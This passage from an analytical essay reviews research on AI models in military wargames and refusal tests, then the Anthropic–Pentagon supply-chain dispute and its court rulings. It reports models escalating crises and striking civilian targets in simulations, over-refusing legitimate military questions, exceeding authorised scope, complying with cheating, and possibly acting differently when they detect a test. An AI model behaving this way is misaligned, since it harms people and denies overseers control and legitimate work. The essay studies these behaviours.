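Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The estimates are also imprecise, with only 30 simulations per model. The only statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The setting made little difference to civilian strikes. No human officers played the same game, so the results can't show whether the models are worse than people. They also don't measure obedience, because the models were running countries rather than taking orders from a commander.

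### Escalation in crisis games

Earlier simulations tested whether models escalate crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. They also cite similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China.

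Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found escalation in newer models too. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could announce one action and take another. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

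That last finding may be less alarming than it sounds, because every game ended with a winner and backing down may have looked like losing. Deadlines also strongly affected who won. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude won all of its open-ended games but only 33% of those with a deadline.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports similar results from a simpler set of 320 games. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 42.5% of those in which the players could communicate. When the four models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. An army that tested a model only in open-ended exercises might therefore misjudge how the model would behave with a deadline.

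*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a scenario about a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the wording emphasised coercion. In one game, Mistral Large 3 reached the highest escalation score while justifying its moves in legal and institutional language and telling few detectable lies. Advice written this way might reassure a captain that the action was lawful.

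The best evidence on how stable the models' choices are comes from Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that helps build planning software for the Pentagon. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with real countries as the main actors. The options were no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. Two Chinese models were at the extremes, with ERNIE choosing a nuclear option in 8% of its answers and GLM in 23%. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose no escalation more often than any other model (58%), but it also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%).

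Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This inconsistency makes a single run weak evidence that a model tends to escalate, though it doesn't overturn the 2024 findings. It is also a problem for anyone who wants a model to restrain a commander, because if asking again often changes the advice, a commander who dislikes the first answer can repeat the question until he gets one he likes.

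Fujimoto and Benz think the escalation findings suggest a model might ignore a supervisor's direct orders if it reasoned that a nuclear strike was worth the harm. The 2024 simulations don't test this, because the models were playing decision-makers. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Going beyond that scope is different from refusing an order on principle.

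### Refusing legitimate questions

The armed forces' practical complaint is that models refuse too much. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic and common but also likely to trigger refusals. The table shows some of the results. The remaining responses were mostly vague or blank.

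| Model | Refused | Answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ones are unsuitable. The company keeps most of its test questions private, so outsiders can't easily judge how many of the refusals were needless. Still, the model with the fewest refusals refused a quarter of the questions.

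In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. This is compatible with the veterans' result, because the veterans looked for questions that models would refuse, whereas Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs to avoid violence and asked only which rule applied. Neither test measures how often a model would refuse during an ordinary week of staff work, which an army would need to know to estimate how many of the model's refusals were mistaken.

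ARMOR recorded few refusals. Some came from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, which refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". A model that refuses because of such terms hasn't made a legal judgement, and it would offer little protection against an unlawful order worded more mildly.

GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of how much the form of a request matters. It refused 95.2% of the veterans' questions, yet it was one of the eight models in the nuclear benchmark, where refusals were rare. Even GLM, which had the most refusals and failed answers in that benchmark, refused only 5 of its roughly 47,600 prompts. The rates probably differ because the benchmark asked models to choose from a fixed list, while the veterans asked for information that safety training teaches models to withhold.

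*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused harmless questions more often when the user first claimed official authority that the model couldn't verify. The test was about legal work, but the paper predicts the same problem for military users. Suspicion of such claims has some value because anyone can make them, but a model that becomes more suspicious of everyone who gives a rank would hinder real officers.

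### One model in four tests

Four of these studies tested GPT-4o, which helps separate the effect of the task from differences between models. The researchers may have used different versions of it, though.

| What GPT-4o had to do | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Answer questions about military law and ethics | 95.4% correct |
| Respond to openly unlawful wartime requests | Refused 98.8% |
| Choose actions for countries in an air war | Struck civilian targets in about a third of simulations |
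| Report die rolls for a user who wanted full cheating | Complied 98% of the time |

The model had evidently learned most of the rules, but whether it followed them depended on the task. The captain's situation is closer to the last two rows than to the second, because her model would probably receive an unlawful strike as one item in a routine job. None of these tests reproduces her main difficulty, a plausible but false label that a superior has already accepted.

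Models might also behave differently if they detect that they are in a test. Invented countries and lists of 30 actions make the test look like a game, and a model may choose a strike on a refugee camp because it treats the exercise as fiction. It could also behave better than usual if it treats the exercise as a check on its conduct. The results can't separate these effects from how the model would behave in real use.

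The tests also go out of date quickly. The results on cheating, unlawful requests and civilian targets, and the refusal rates on the veterans' questions, come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The 2026 crisis studies found that newer models still escalated and were sensitive to wording and deadlines, but most of the models they tested date from 2025. Of those named here, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview appears to have been released in 2026. Armed forces may also use versions adapted for military work, and results from public models are only a rough guide to how those versions behave.

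## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts and has so far won in one and lost in the other. The court papers give unusually detailed evidence of why a military might reject a supplier, and a model, that may refuse its requests.

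### The contract and the two exclusions

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, with both prohibitions in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California treated this history as undisputed in her 27 August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

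Neither exclusion seems to cover the captain's target-nomination program, because a person still decides on each strike. The ban on autonomous warfare would apply if Claude identified a target, judged that it met the criteria for an attack, and launched the weapon itself.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not these two. In a January memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

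Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger to national security.

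Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

### What each side was defending

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection should lapse if Claude becomes reliable enough. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, a concern that would grow as models improved.

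Amodei also said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Besides its technical arguments, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

The Pentagon's case was mostly about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves commanders unsure what the system will do.

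NTD also reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude in either of the excluded ways. If so, the exclusions would have made little difference to it at first, though a government can reasonably refuse to give up an option it may want later. Anthropic could not rely on the assurance for long, because a statement about present plans does not prevent the Pentagon from changing them.

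Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. This is the most worrying claim for a commander, because no army would want to telephone a company in the middle of an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The offer Michael described would also have loosened the policy, because that limit would otherwise have had no exceptions.

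OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force" and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, argued that the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI what it claimed it could never accept from Anthropic. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

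Both criticisms could be right. By Altman's description, OpenAI got its principles into the contract, but they largely restated rules that the Pentagon already had and can change. Anthropic's exclusions would have stayed the same even if those rules changed. Requiring human responsibility is also a weaker limit than banning autonomous weapons, because a major who sends out a tank-hunting drone is responsible for it even though the drone chooses the target.

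### Contract limits, trained refusals and access

The dispute conflates three ways a supplier might restrict a military customer. The court record shows that Anthropic took a different position on each.

| Restriction | How it works | Anthropic's position with Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract limit | The customer promises not to use the model for something, but the model may still do it | Anthropic had two such limits, and could neither see nor block a breach |
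| Trained refusal | The model declines a task, whatever the contract allows | Anthropic trains each model before delivery, and the Pentagon tests it before use |
| Access after deployment | The supplier changes the model or switches it off while the customer is using it | Anthropic had no such access |

If the major's army put Claude in the drone and sent it out to choose its own targets, that would break the contract, but Anthropic wouldn't know. The drone would fly anyway unless Claude's training led it to decline. If Claude declined, the army could not fix the problem by renegotiating the contract and would need a different model.

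Access after deployment would be the most dangerous of the three in wartime, because a supplier could use it to stop a system that had worked the day before. In his memo of 2 March, which set out the Pentagon's reasons, Michael relied heavily on this possibility, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". But Anthropic submitted evidence that deployed models don't change and that it can't access them, and the government did not rebut this evidence.

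The government then changed its argument. According to Anthropic's brief, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the Pentagon said it was now worried that the company might secretly train limits into a future model and that the department's tests might not catch them.

That concern is more plausible. In the tests described earlier, models' refusals varied with the wording and form of the request, so a model could pass an evaluation and still unexpectedly refuse a request in use. But those tests give little reason to single out Anthropic, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused far more of the veterans' military questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The versions that governments use may behave differently.

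### Judge Lin's ruling

One designation relied on section 3252 of title 10, a military procurement law. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary. She also held that the government should have let the company respond first, and that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She ruled against the president's and Hegseth's February orders too.

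In the Northern District of California ruling, Lin called the government's record "slim". The government's entire rationale was Michael's four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. After giving up its claim about access, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon did not trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

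Lin also thought officials' actions did not match their words, because they had not treated Anthropic like a company they believed to be a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

The email is strong evidence, but it has another possible explanation. Michael may have thought Anthropic an acceptable supplier only with the "all lawful uses" clause. That would make the designation a bargaining tool, which is still far from a response to the sabotage that the statute describes.

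Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and she did not argue that a military must accept a supplier's limits. She objected to the penalties that went beyond changing vendors. Hegseth's February order, for example, would have stopped a company that supplied the army with boots from using Claude in its accounts department.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other designation used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and Anthropic had to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

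FASCSA is broader than section 3252 in two ways. It covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, and it includes the risk that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority decided that manipulation depends on how a supplier's actions affect the product and need not be malicious, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but he thought it a "certainty" that the company manipulated how Claude works.

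The D.C. Circuit majority therefore treated Claude's training as the source of the risk. Its opinion describes how Anthropic builds safety restrictions into the model and trains it to follow a constitution. The majority considered this enough to create a risk, even though Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual limits through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

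This argument has some merit, because a company that says a use violates its values might well train its next model to refuse it. But Anthropic could have trained Claude to refuse even if it had signed the Pentagon's clause, and every other developer can do the same with its own models. The clause would have added a promise, whose value depends on trust, the one reason that Lin found remaining. The Pentagon could answer that it had more grounds to trust a supplier that had accepted its terms than one that had publicly refused them.

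The majority's evidence that Claude might fail in an operation was weaker. The opinion notes that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The refusals described in the California ruling took place in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The refusals show that a general-purpose model can obstruct legitimate government work, but they are little evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat.

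The courts also gave different accounts of a dispute over a military operation. RedState says that Anthropic's filings included press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The D.C. Circuit wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in the operation left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed". Lin wrote that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, but that the record didn't show what the concern was. She added that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Neither account mentions a refusal by Claude during the operation.

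The Pentagon also warned that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The majority found that concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The concern is strongest when a model has been trained to refuse and the situation is urgent. If Claude declined to pass on a warning of an incoming missile, the crew might have no time to find another tool. Staff could more easily work around a refusal to rank buildings for a strike the next morning. A contract limit alone would not stop the software in either case, though a commander who obeyed it might have fewer tools.

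The court did not have to decide how likely any of this was. Steptoe explains that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. In April the same court had declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

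### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. According to MeriTalk, she wrote that Congress passed FASCSA to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. In her view, the decision would make contractors choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. Steptoe reports that she would have required malicious intent under FASCSA, as under section 3252.

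The statute's wording favors her reading, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously added functions, which suggests that Congress had similar conduct in mind. If controlling how a product works counts as manipulating it, then a company manipulates its software by making it lock out users after five wrong passwords. Even under the majority's reading, the Secretary must find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But Lin found nothing in the record to show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

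Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They warned that developers may stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

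*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. The court had still not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Until it does, the FASCSA designation stays in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

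The two rulings interpret different statutes, so both can stand, but they conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority found that officials excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term. This makes it risky to generalise from the case. If Lin is right, the case shows more about one administration's response to criticism than about military needs, and a quieter company with the same limits might only have lost the contract. Even if the majority is right, the case involves one company and one government, at a time when other suppliers were available. A country with only one capable supplier might have accepted the company's limits.

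The Pentagon's objection to outside vetoes probably applies more widely, since it follows from how armies assign authority. MeriTalk reports that, after the ruling, Michael welcomed the prospect that companies would be unable to "insert their opinions in the chain of command". An army with several suppliers can also replace one that refuses, much as the major can replace the captain.

### Who decides what is lawful

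Neither side claimed a right to break the law, but the "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon judge, in the first instance, whether a use is lawful. Anthropic can't see what officials ask Claude to do, so it would rarely know enough to object, and a court might never hear of the case. The arrangement resembles the American presumption that military orders are lawful, although an officer who is given an order knows what it requires.

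The "lawful use" clause restricts autonomous weapons very little. Pentagon policy allows them after a senior review, and the law of war doesn't prohibit them as a class. A lawyer could still conclude that a particular mission was unlawful, for example if the major sent the drone over a crowded town. But the clause provides no standard for deciding whether two hours over farmland is too long.

The problem is clearer with surveillance. Suppose an agency buys legally sold location records, collects public posts, and has a model combine them into profiles of ten million Americans. Each step might be lawful, and there may be no court ruling on the combination. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would let the agency go ahead until a court or Congress stopped it, while Anthropic's exclusion would probably put the agency in breach of contract from the start.

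The exclusion has a similar weakness because someone must decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or "autonomous" warfare. If Anthropic decides, an unelected company is interpreting a limit on national defence. If the Pentagon decides, the exclusion restrains it only as far as its own lawyers allow. The parties could have named an arbitrator with a security clearance, but arbitration would be too slow for decisions during an attack.

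Congress has the best claim to settle the general questions. It could define the surveillance it wants to forbid and say when a person must approve an attack, and those rules would apply to every supplier. This would answer the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives and much of Anthropic's complaint about outdated law, but it would not settle factual questions in individual cases, such as whether a particular building is a headquarters.

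In principle, a supplier could accept "any lawful use" and still train its model to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, since the clause gives no right to carry those out. But the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of FASCSA makes this risky. If a model refused to help bomb a hospital, its maker would still have deliberately limited what it does, and the maker's good motive would be no defence. The Pentagon would have to show that excluding the company was necessary, and it could argue that a model trained to refuse unlawful strikes might also refuse a lawful one by mistake.
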